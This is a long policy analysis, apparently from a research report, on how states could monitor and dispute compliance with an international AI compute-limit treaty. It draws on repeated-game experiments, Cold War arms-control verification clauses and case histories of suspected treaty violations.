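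The comparison is not a severe test of the theory, which only just ruled out cooperation in the control treatment. Cooperation with independent signals needed a continuation probability of at least 0.81, and the experiment used 0.8. Chatting beforehand may also have made subjects friendlier. Still, the experiment shows that detecting more violations need not produce more cooperation, at least when the response to a proven violation is permanent. The subjects rarely discussed in advance what they would do about a mismatch. Two governments could agree beforehand on a penalty of fixed length, but the experiment did not test this.

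The case closest to two intelligence services is still missing from these experiments. *Exchanging Private Information to Sustain Cooperation in Noisy, Indefinitely Repeated Interactions*, a registered plan by Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2020), described further treatments in which subjects would see private signals and could report them, truthfully or not, after every round. The researchers planned to run these only if the two public treatments differed significantly, and those treatments did not. The study's registry entry, last updated in December 2025, lists no results.

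### From students to governments

These experiments differ from an AI agreement in ways that mostly made cooperation easier.

The subjects in these experiments knew exactly how often signals were wrong. Dvorak and Fehrler had theirs answer questions about the rules before playing. An intelligence agency that suspects a hidden training run doesn't know its error rate and may never learn whether it was right. Kayaba and colleagues' results suggest that people retaliate too weakly on evidence they know to be poor. Governments that overrated their evidence might instead retaliate too often.

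Subjects also had many chances to learn. After each game, Aoyagi and colleagues showed both players the full record of choices and signals, so subjects could see how often they had punished an innocent partner. The gap between cooperation rates after good and bad signals grew from about 25 points in the first game to more than 50 in the last. Two governments would play only one game and might wait decades for each other's archives to open.

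The early games are therefore a better guide to governments than the late ones, and they show more defection. Under private monitoring, Dvorak and Fehrler estimate that always defecting accounted for 71% of play in the first three games without chat, 37% with chat beforehand and 18% with chat before every round. In the last three games, those shares fell to 52%, 2% and zero. Chat before every round made a large difference even among beginners.

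The stakes were tiny in Konstanz, where defecting against a cooperative partner gained a player 16 euro cents on average. A subject who trusted a cheat lost some of the evening's earnings, but a government that did so might fear a lasting military disadvantage. Many subjects also behaved as if they would cooperate whatever they saw, even when the signals were noisy, and a defence ministry is unlikely to do the same.

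All these games had two players and two choices. Aoyagi and colleagues also describe experiments by Duffy and Ochs in which subjects in a small group were paired with different members and saw only what happened in their own pair. Cooperation was possible in theory, but the subjects did not sustain it. An agreement among many states, each watching only some of the others, could have the same weakness.

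The most important difference between the experiments and national intelligence is that the subjects had no secrets to protect. Their honesty is much better evidence about people who can speak freely than about an intelligence agency, which could lose its best source by reporting honestly.

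## What treaties say about national technical means and concealment

For half a century, Washington and Moscow checked each other's compliance with arms treaties without having to disclose what their intelligence agencies had found. The treaties protected this monitoring by having each side promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide the weapons it had agreed to limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reuses this wording, which diplomats wrote for missile launchers and radars, in a draft treaty led by the United States and China.

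### The 1972 formula

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Article XII requires each party to check compliance using the national technical means "at its disposal", in a manner consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". Neither party may interfere with means the other uses in that manner, or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", but neither has to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The two governments signed the *SALT I Interim Agreement* on the same day to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, and its Article V has the same terms. In *Verification of Compliance with the ABM Treaty*, Garwin and Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with the precedent of openly accepting such monitoring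 and banning interference with it.

The weapons suited this kind of checking because they were large enough for satellites to count. Around its capital, for example, each side could have at most 100 launchers and six radar complexes, each no more than three kilometres across.

Neither text defines national technical means. *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of a much later treaty, describes them only as systems, "such as reconnaissance satellites", that collect information useful for verification. A full list would have revealed what each side could see. But without one, a government might disrupt a sensor it didn't know about. The ABM Treaty therefore set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, whose tasks included discussing "unintended interference".

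The treaties' protection of national technical means doesn't cover human espionage, because an informant is not a technical means. The treaties neither permit nor forbid recruiting informants, and B breaks no promise about verification if it arrests one of A's. Hacking is harder to classify, because it is technical but happens inside the other state's networks, and governments could argue either way about whether international law allows it. If it doesn't, B is free to expel the intruder. This gap mattered less for missile silos than it would for AI, where much of the evidence is on computers.

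The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 defines more fully how states may use national intelligence. Under Article IV, a state can request an inspection based on data from the treaty's own sensor network, technical information from the state's national means, or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must vote for the inspection. An informant's report is not technical information, so it can't support a request by itself. When China signed the treaty, it declared that it opposed the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty in the name of verification. An AI agreement that relied on informants would have to overcome that objection.

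### When secrecy becomes concealment

The 1972 texts forbid only deliberate concealment, and they exempt existing practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed that the ban applied to submarines in port or being fitted out. The record lists this as a unilateral statement and gives no Soviet reply. When the American negotiator said that a "significantly increased" missile silo meant one enlarged by more than 10–15 percent, however, the Soviet negotiator answered that this matched his side's understanding. Both governments therefore knew that they shared a rule about silos, but they had no such assurance about covered submarines.

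The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979, or SALT II, defines deliberate concealment as measures "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". This definition depends on motive, which can't be seen in satellite images. For shelters over missile silos, the negotiators dropped the test of motive and banned any that impede verification, whatever their purpose.

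SALT II also had a rule for telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. A foreign listening station can use them to estimate features that the treaty limited, such as a missile's weight and payload. Each side could encrypt its telemetry, except where "deliberate denial" of the information would impede verification. The listening side might not know which measurements were being hidden. To complain effectively, it would have to explain which measurements it needed, which would reveal something about what it could normally receive and interpret. The rule didn't prevent disputes, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan cited Soviet encryption of telemetry among his reasons for abandoning SALT II in 1986.

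The *New START Treaty*, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, forbids concealment measures that impede verification. Article X leaves out the word "deliberate", so a government can't defend concealment by saying that it meant no harm. But the two governments also agreed to exempt concealment practices at bases for intercontinental missiles, as well as "environmental shelters" for weapons. According to the American analysis, banning these would disrupt normal operations. Mobile missiles could also go anywhere after leaving their bases, according to the analysis, because missiles that are hard to find are more likely to survive an attack, which makes a first strike less attractive.

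### Clearer signals that stay private

A ban on concealment helps each side see more accurately, but neither learns what the other has seen. Misunderstandings therefore become less common but no easier to resolve. Suppose that in the example of A and B, a ban halves both agencies' error rates, from 10% to 5%, and the errors remain independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in an honest round falls from 19% to just under 10%, and a hidden run becomes easier to detect. But when a false alarm occurs, the chance that only one government has it rises slightly, from about 95% to 97%.

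The ban also helps because a government can object to concealment with less risk to its sources than if it objected to the violation that the concealment might hide. If B spreads netting over a building site, B knows that A can see the netting from above, and it can expect A to object. A can ask about the netting without revealing anything it has learned about the building underneath.

Some treaties went beyond non-concealment and required the parties to show or hand over evidence. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The presidential message, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, mentions "cooperative measures to enhance verification by national technical means". Under Article XII, either side could request a display at a base for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, which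 were still legal. Within six hours, the host had to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles into the open, then leave them there until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year, for at most three years.

When A requests a display, B learns which base A is examining, when, and roughly what the satellite picture will show. The display makes a private signal nearly public, but A has to reveal which base interests it, and B has several hours to prepare. A display can confirm what is at a declared base but provides no information about a secret one.

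Scher and colleagues describe how START I, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, required each side to share almost all the telemetry from its missile tests, along with any equipment and formatting details needed to interpret it. Both sides therefore knew they had the same data. New START required less, with telemetry exchanged only by mutual agreement, on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. It still provided for inspections and regular data on weapons, but barred either side from publishing locations, site diagrams or the identifying numbers of individual weapons without the other's consent. Governments can therefore share data with each other while keeping it from everyone else.

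Article VIII of New START covers innocent activities that look suspicious. A government that decides its own actions "may lead to ambiguous situations" has to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, for instance by giving information in advance. Almost-public monitoring depends on governments being aware in this way of how their conduct looks from outside. The duty is weak because it begins only when B itself decides there is an ambiguity. If B doesn't, A can raise its concern in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's successor to the 1972 commission.

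### What has applied since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last treaty in force in which the United States and Russia promised not to interfere with each other's verification satellites or hide nuclear weapons from them.

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| **SALT I Interim Agreement** | 1972–1977 | Expired |
| **ABM Treaty** | 1972–2002 | United States withdrew |
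| **SALT II** | Never | Signed in 1979 but not ratified |
| **INF Treaty** | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew |
| **START I** | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| **New START** | 2011–2026 | Expired |

The Test-Ban Treaty has similar protections for national technical means, but it has never entered into force.

Much of New START's verification stopped before the treaty ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says the United States and Russia made eighteen inspection visits a year until the COVID-19 pandemic, and that inspections never resumed. Inspectors had been able to check how many warheads a missile carried, which is much harder to judge by satellite. An American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found only that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Two governments are most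 likely to disagree about evidence of a small excess, whether it is above a warhead limit or a compute threshold.

Before the treaty expired, Russia offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year, without verification. Trump called the idea good when a reporter asked about it but didn't take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). It was unclear whether even an informal understanding existed. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But when a reporter asked on the day the treaty expired whether there was a temporary agreement, the White House press secretary replied, "Not to my knowledge" (The War Zone, *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*).

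A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia's continued respect for the limits would depend on American conduct, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* In game-theoretic terms, this is conditional cooperation under private monitoring, because Russia would judge American conduct from its own intelligence. Neither side has a treaty duty to make its forces visible.

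Talks have not filled the gap. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow and Washington had no dialogue on the subject six months after the expiry. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches.

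Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he expects estimates of Russian forces to widen and commanders to ask for more weapons as a result. Uncertainty could thus lead to an arms build-up even if no one commits a violation. The Council's article also warns that analysts who see a disturbance in an early-warning satellite may now suspect an attack, whereas they had more reason to look for a technical fault while the pledge of non-interference held.

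Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, says a formal agreement also means that when someone deviates, "there's an understanding that that matters". Without one, if Russia deployed extra warheads today, Washington might see them clearly but have no agreed rule to cite.

### The November 2025 draft on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at all mental tasks. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a monitored facility.

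Article X of the draft repeats the ABM Treaty's rules on non-interference, deliberate concealment and the use of national technical means, but omits the sentence that protects current practices. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that national technical means would not detect every dangerous violation.

Unlike the nuclear treaties, the draft therefore provides for human sources. Governments would have to protect people who report violations in good faith to the agreement's institutions or to another government, and offer them asylum. China could not lawfully prosecute an engineer who told the United States about a secret training run, nor could the United States prosecute one who told China. China objected to human intelligence in the test-ban negotiations, so this may be among the hardest provisions to negotiate.

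A joint organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would collect declarations, inspection results and monitoring data. The United States and China would also each run an independent verification effort based on their own intelligence. The joint body would pass everything it received or produced to both of them and could not filter it. Besides their own secret intelligence, both governments would then have a large common file, and each would know that the other had it.

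The no-filtering rule becomes a problem if one side wants to share secret intelligence. Suppose an American source reports a hidden group of chips in China and Washington gives the report to the joint body. The body would have to pass it to Beijing. The draft also requires the body to protect state secrets and informants' identities, and the commentary says that intelligence services must be confident that the risk to their methods is minimal. But removing a name may not hide the source, so Washington would probably keep its best evidence to itself.

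Either government could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. The Executive Council would have to make that decision by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so in a dispute between the two, the accused government could block the inspection. No single state has such a veto under the Test-Ban Treaty.

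If inspection fails, a government with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls protective actions. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and are normally a last resort after sanctions and appeals. The other parties agree not to treat a justified action as a provocation. The acting government must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but the draft doesn't require it to publish its evidence. An innocent target would be unable to tell an honest mistake from a pretext. The council would review each action, but it would again decide by agreement between governments that might be on opposite sides.

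### What would count as concealment at a data centre

The nuclear clauses don't transfer easily to data centres, where most of what matters is indoors because chips need protection from weather and dust. An exemption for environmental shelters like the one in New START would cover the whole building, while a ban on roofs like SALT II's rule for silos would make data centres impossible to run.

Power supplies are ambiguous too. A company may bury its cables to protect them from storms, or build its own generators because the local grid can't provide enough electricity. Both make the site's power consumption harder to judge from outside. A rule against anything that impedes verification would prohibit them, but a rule against deliberate concealment would allow them unless A could prove the company intended to conceal something. Some acts would be hard to defend under either rule, such as installing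 fake cooling equipment or moving chips only when no satellites are overhead.

Comparing encrypted data-centre traffic with missile telemetry can mislead. Missiles broadcast their test data by radio, and SALT II limited encryption so that a listener could use the signals to check compliance with the treaty. A data centre's traffic includes customers' files and sometimes the finished AI model, and without encryption anyone who tapped the line could steal them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that no AI company had yet reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield wants governments to require stricter digital, physical and personnel security as AI becomes more capable. Each improvement would also shut out foreign intelligence agencies, including those checking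 compliance.

Restoring the sentence on current practices would settle some of these arguments, but it would protect almost everything that developers already do, from windowless buildings to secrecy about customers. It would also become outdated quickly, because companies keep changing how they build data centres. Without it, developers that tightened their security after signing might have to justify every new fence and firewall.

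SALT II's counting rules offer a more practical model. The treaty counted every launcher of a type developed and tested for missiles with several independently targeted warheads, whatever the missile inside carried. It also required certain aircraft to have "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed what they could and could not do. An AI agreement could likewise count every building with a power supply above a certain size as a possible training site unless its owner demonstrated otherwise. Governments would then argue less about what was running inside, although owners of ordinary cloud centres would have to prove that they were not training AI there.

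That proof would usually require access. Scher and colleagues note that, with the methods of 2025, chips joined by slow network cables could run existing AI models but could not effectively train large new ones. Slow cables are a functional difference of the kind SALT II used for aircraft, but they aren't visible from a satellite. Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest cases. The draft allows them more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, and it requires that any AI chips the joint body can't verify be switched off.

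Advance notice would burden the owners less. If B planned a large computing centre for weather forecasting, it could tell A before construction began and explain which features might look suspicious. A would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, but B would know what A was likely to see and why it might cause alarm.

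## Case histories: publicising, raising privately or tolerating a suspected violation

If A doesn't believe B's explanation of a suspicious building, it can accuse B publicly, raise the matter privately, or say nothing and keep watching. Governments have done all three, sometimes within a single dispute.

### What each choice costs

A public accusation may win over allies and voters, but it can also ruin the intelligence source behind it. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this conflict a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see and had time to destroy the graves. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American photographs of Soviet missiles helped President Kennedy win support. But five months later, according to internal memos that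 Carnegie and Carson cite, the director of the CIA warned that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

Leaving out the sensitive details doesn't solve the problem, because others then have to take the accuser's word. The dilemma disappears only if the accuser has little to gain by speaking, or if the suspect already knows the detection method or can't evade it.

Publicity can also damage the agreement itself. A third state that learns of a violation may feel threatened, or conclude that breaking the rules is more common and less shameful than it had thought. American officials worried about this when they discovered secret nuclear weapons programmes. By 1969, Washington had concluded that Israel had nuclear weapons and would not give them up under any pressure. Officials feared that if this became public, Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and countries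 elsewhere would stay out of the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test its weapons nor announce them.

Washington also kept quiet about programmes in Pakistan, India, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In 1975 it publicised South Korea's programme because it had the leverage to stop it. Officials spoke to the countries that might sell South Korea nuclear technology and leaked the story to newspapers, and Seoul suspended the programme by the end of 1976. Officials didn't expect to stop Brazil's programme, but they didn't expect other countries to follow Brazil either, so they disclosed what they knew.

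The files on these cases show that officials feared publicity would set off a chain of new programmes, but they can't show whether it would have. Silence also does harm later, because once other governments know that the best-informed state sometimes keeps violations secret, they can no longer be reassured when it accuses nobody.

### Telling an inspectorate in confidence

Some international bodies already accept intelligence in confidence, as the neutral body discussed earlier would. For example, the United States helped to set up the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but at first withheld intelligence linking leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, the United States handed over evidence that helped prosecutors to indict Slobodan Milošević.

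In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They collected data on governments' disclosures of intelligence to the agency and analysed all cases of nuclear proliferation. When the agency became better at protecting secrets, governments shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

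The first finding is easier to accept than the second. The agency began to change after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from the agency's inspectors. That discovery also led governments to back tougher inspections, and the end of the Cold War changed many states' reasons for wanting a bomb, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in suspected facilities came from better confidentiality. Carnegie and Carson also point out that governments can choose which secrets to share and so steer the inspectors towards their rivals.

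*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains that inspectorates and intelligence agencies need each other because the agencies are flexible and better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while inspectorates have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. When an agency shares a lead, it puts its source at risk, and the inspectorate risks its reputation by accepting it. After the Associated Press obtained a leaked graph from the investigation of Iran's nuclear work, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, warned that poorly vetted outside information could seriously compromise the IAEA's credibility.

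A and B have no inspectorate, so they can only publicise a suspected violation, raise it privately or tolerate it. The four disputes below differ in how long the accused government was unaware of the suspicion.

| | Suspected activity | Accused government learned of the suspicion | Public charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Krasnoyarsk radar** | Under construction by 1983 | 1983 | 1984 | Soviet Union admitted violation in 1989 |
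| **Russian 9M729 missile** | Flight tests from the late 2000s | 2013 | 2014 | Treaty ended in 2019 |
| **Syrian reactor** | Nearly complete by 2007 | September 2007, from an air strike | April 2008 | IAEA found in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor |
| **Alleged Chinese nuclear test** | June 2020 | February 2026 at the latest | February 2026 | Unresolved in November 2026 |

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

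The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

The American delegation raised the radar that autumn in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. Their rules kept the proceedings private unless both sides agreed to publish them. American newspapers had already reported the radar that summer.

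Soviet delegates answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Each government therefore knew that the other knew about the building, but they disagreed about its purpose. In January 1984, President Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation outright. Moscow responded by complaining about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

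In September 1987, the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the unfinished radar site. They left doubting that the radar was suited to directing a missile defence, but its location still broke the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted this in October 1989, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. He said the country's leaders had not known the whole truth at first. Mikhail Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had come to power after construction began, so some of the earlier denials may have been sincere.

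The commission gave the two sides a place to argue but couldn't make either concede. They settled only after the Soviet leadership had changed and relations had improved. Still, the treaty survived six years of open dispute about a real violation, and neither side built a nationwide defence in response.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The evidence against Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was much harder to show. The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test could look legal, and the violation was clear only to someone who knew that both involved the same missile.

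American officials first raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and Russia denied any violation. The United States told its NATO allies in early 2014 and published its finding that July, without naming the missile. Russian officials replied that they did not know which missile the Americans meant, although according to the State Department, American diplomats had privately given them the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests.

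An outsider could not tell who was right. Publishing the coordinates would have helped other governments judge, but it would also have shown them and Russia's engineers how closely the United States could follow a test flight. Washington disclosed much less than it later did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The United States named the 9M729 publicly in November 2017, after Russia had begun to deploy it. Russia then acknowledged that a missile of that name existed but said its range was below 500 kilometres. NATO as a whole endorsed the American finding only in December 2018, more than five years after the first private complaint. In January 2019, Russia displayed the launcher and the missile's container to foreign military officers. The Americans stayed away, since they could learn little about the missile's range from a parked launcher. The United States left the treaty in August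 2019.

Allies might well have acted together sooner if they had seen the evidence, but earlier disclosure might not have saved the treaty. Russian leaders had complained since the 2000s that it bound them while their neighbours built the kind of missile it banned. If Moscow had decided that it wanted the missile more than the treaty, disclosing the evidence earlier would only have ended the treaty sooner.

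### Syria's reactor

In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the United States photographs from inside a large building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American analysts agreed that it was a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared to the IAEA. They were much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

American officials considered exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under inspection, but Israeli leaders feared that Syria would use negotiations to gain time. Syria did not know that others had discovered the reactor until Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007.

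Neither Israel nor the United States explained the attack at first. American officials later said they had kept quiet because publicity might have put pressure on Syria to retaliate. President Assad's government could instead play down the strike, and it cleared away the ruins and put up another building on the site.

In April 2008, Washington released photographs and briefed the IAEA. Disclosing images from inside the building was by then much less risky, because the reactor had been destroyed and there was nothing left to watch. But the disclosure came too late for inspectors to examine the building intact. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, criticised Washington for withholding the information and Israel for bombing the site before his staff could inspect it. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused to let them return,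 and the agency took three more years to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Israel's secrecy achieved its purpose, since the reactor never ran and no war followed. But the method is of little use to A and B, who would need to keep cooperating after the dispute. Israel wanted to destroy one building and had no bargain with Syria to preserve.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020

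At 9:18 GMT on 22 June 2020, a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan recorded a small tremor from the area of Lop Nor, China's old nuclear test site. More than five and a half years later, on 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on the day of the tremor. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the test-ban treaty. In a 2019 compliance report, the United States had expressed only "concerns" about activity at Chinese test sites.

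DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock wave. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's sensor network, responded the same day that it had found no event consistent with a test. Its network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Five days later, a Chinese ambassador cited the CTBTO's finding to rebut the American charge, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the finding is weak evidence against smaller tests, because the network would usually find nothing even if there had been a ten-ton explosion.

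On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw added that the tremor had a magnitude of about 2.75. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* reports that the data suggested a nuclear explosion of ten tons. A later CTBTO (2026) statement mentioned two very small events twelve seconds apart, with coordinates about 60 kilometres from each other. The organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

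Liang reports that NORSAR, an independent Norwegian research foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found a pattern of waves that could fit an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when the data come mainly from one good station. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test in images of the site. This is weak evidence against a test, because a state that hid one from seismic stations would probably have hidden it from satellites too.

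Decoupling makes the size of the alleged test uncertain as well. According to a US National Academies study cited by Liang, detonating a device in a rock cavity could reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If the apparent yield was ten tons, the true yield could have been 200 to 400 tons. But nobody outside China knows whether there was a cavity, and if the tremor was an earthquake, there was no yield.

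Of the four disputes, this one comes closest to public monitoring. Makanchi belongs to the treaty's network, so many governments can examine the same record. They still don't agree on what it shows, because the signal is close to the limit of what analysts can interpret from the network's data. The seismic data also can't support DiNanno's claim that China concealed the tests because it knew they broke its commitments. If Washington has secret evidence for that, other governments have to take it on trust. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) found that, as of 17 February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge.

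The United States' own plans make its accusation harder to trust. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the country would resume nuclear testing, and DiNanno referred to that decision just before he accused China. Beijing called the charge a pretext. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, which opposes a return to testing, calls the seismic data inconclusive. The charge may still be true, but a government that wanted an excuse to test would have made the same accusation, so the accusation alone is weak evidence.

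The known private talks came after the public charge. According to WTOP, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in late February, the day after Yeaw repeated the accusation there. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that by September American officials were telling journalists about quiet talks with China on the subject. CNN reported in October that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making such a proposal. On 8 October, Yeaw repeated the charge at a public event at the United Nations, in a presentation that several diplomats found confrontational.

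The United States is also trying to improve its detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help it recognise the kind of test it accuses China of hiding. Better American detection would help settle future disputes only if other governments could see and trust the results.

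On-site inspection would have been the obvious way to settle this case, but the test-ban treaty allows it only once the treaty is in force, and nine more states, including China and the United States, must ratify it first. Even if inspections had been allowed, inspectors arriving in 2026 would have found little, because some of the best evidence of an underground test is radioactive gas that decays within days or months.

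### Why SALT I held

The SALT I agreements of 1972, which provided for no inspections, are the best evidence that national intelligence can be enough to monitor compliance. In 1978, the State Department told the Senate that every Soviet activity it had questioned in the Standing Consultative Commission had either stopped or turned out to be acceptable.

Some of these questions were serious. In 1973, American satellites photographed new silos at Soviet missile bases that might have been illegal launchers. Soviet delegates said they were launch-control posts, and later intelligence confirmed this. The United States also saw signs that the Soviet Union was testing an air-defence radar against long-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty forbade. American delegates raised the matter, and the activity soon stopped. In 1976, before the Americans had complained, Soviet delegates admitted that their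 country was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed to delay sea trials of new missile submarines until the work was finished.

The Soviet side objected in turn to shelters that the US Air Force had put over missile silos in Montana, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. It also complained that the commission's discussions were leaking.

Good satellite evidence explains part of this record. Satellites could count launchers, and each side knew that the other was counting, so the American delegation revealed little about its intelligence when it asked about a silo. But the pictures didn't show what every silo was for. The commission helped because the Soviet delegates could explain a silo's purpose and the Americans could check the explanation against later pictures without first making a public accusation.

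Low stakes probably mattered as much. Each side had more than a thousand land-based missiles, and SALT I did not limit the number of warheads they carried, so forty-one extra launchers would hardly have changed the balance. In the model of A and B, this corresponds to a very small gain from cheating. With *g* = 0.05 and perfect monitoring, cooperation holds if each side gives the next round at least about 5% of the weight of the present one. With a gain this small, almost any signal and penalty would be enough to sustain cooperation.

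These conditions occurred together in the 1970s, along with better relations between Washington and Moscow, so we can't tell from SALT I alone which of them was decisive. The Krasnoyarsk case helps a little to separate them. The signal there was excellent, the same commission was available, and a single unfinished radar had limited military value, yet the dispute went on for six years. Most of the earlier questions had concerned misunderstandings or activities that were easy to stop. The radar was a deliberate and expensive violation, and admitting it meant conceding a point to a hostile American administration. A private forum seems to work well when the accused government is innocent or can give way without losing much, but it can't do much about a government that has decided to cheat.

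The historical record may make private talks look worse than they are, because successful ones leave few traces. Suppose governments raise 20 suspicions in private and settle 15 of them. If all five failures but only three of the settlements become public, a historian would count five failures in eight cases, although private talks had worked three times out of four. Toleration is even harder to count. Washington's silence on Israel is known because archives opened and people talked, but a government keeping quiet about a rival's violation today has good reason to avoid leaving such evidence. Undetected violations may also make agreements like SALT I look better than they were.

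### A suspected training run

Suppose that in March, A's agency finds signs that B is carrying out an undeclared training run well above the compute threshold. How A should respond depends first on where the signs came from.

If A's suspicions came from satellite images of a building and its power supply, A can ask about the building, much as American delegates asked about silos. B may answer that the computers are forecasting the weather. In the 1970s, the United States could check such an answer against later photographs, but no photograph of a data centre will show what its chips are calculating. To check B's answer, A would need to visit the data centre or see records of the computing done there.

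If the signs came from an engineer inside the laboratory, even a private question could lead B to the engineer. A could wait until the engineer had left the country, just as the United States disclosed the photographs from inside the Syrian reactor only after there was nothing left to monitor. But the training run might be over by then. A commission that met twice a year would also be too slow, so A and B would need a way to consult within days.

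The Krasnoyarsk radar stood in the open for six years, and the Soviet Union could show that it had taken the radar down. A finished AI model is a set of files, so even if B deleted one copy in front of A's officials, nobody could prove that it hadn't kept another. A complaint is therefore most useful during the training run, when B can still stop and doesn't yet have the finished model.

Once the model exists, A is in a position like Washington's toward Israel in 1969. It can't undo the violation, and publicity might make other countries abandon the limits. A's own developers would also demand permission to train larger models. An official who valued the agreement might well prefer silence. But A and B are rivals, unlike the United States and Israel, so keeping quiet would leave B with an advantage that A would have to hide from the developers it was still restricting.

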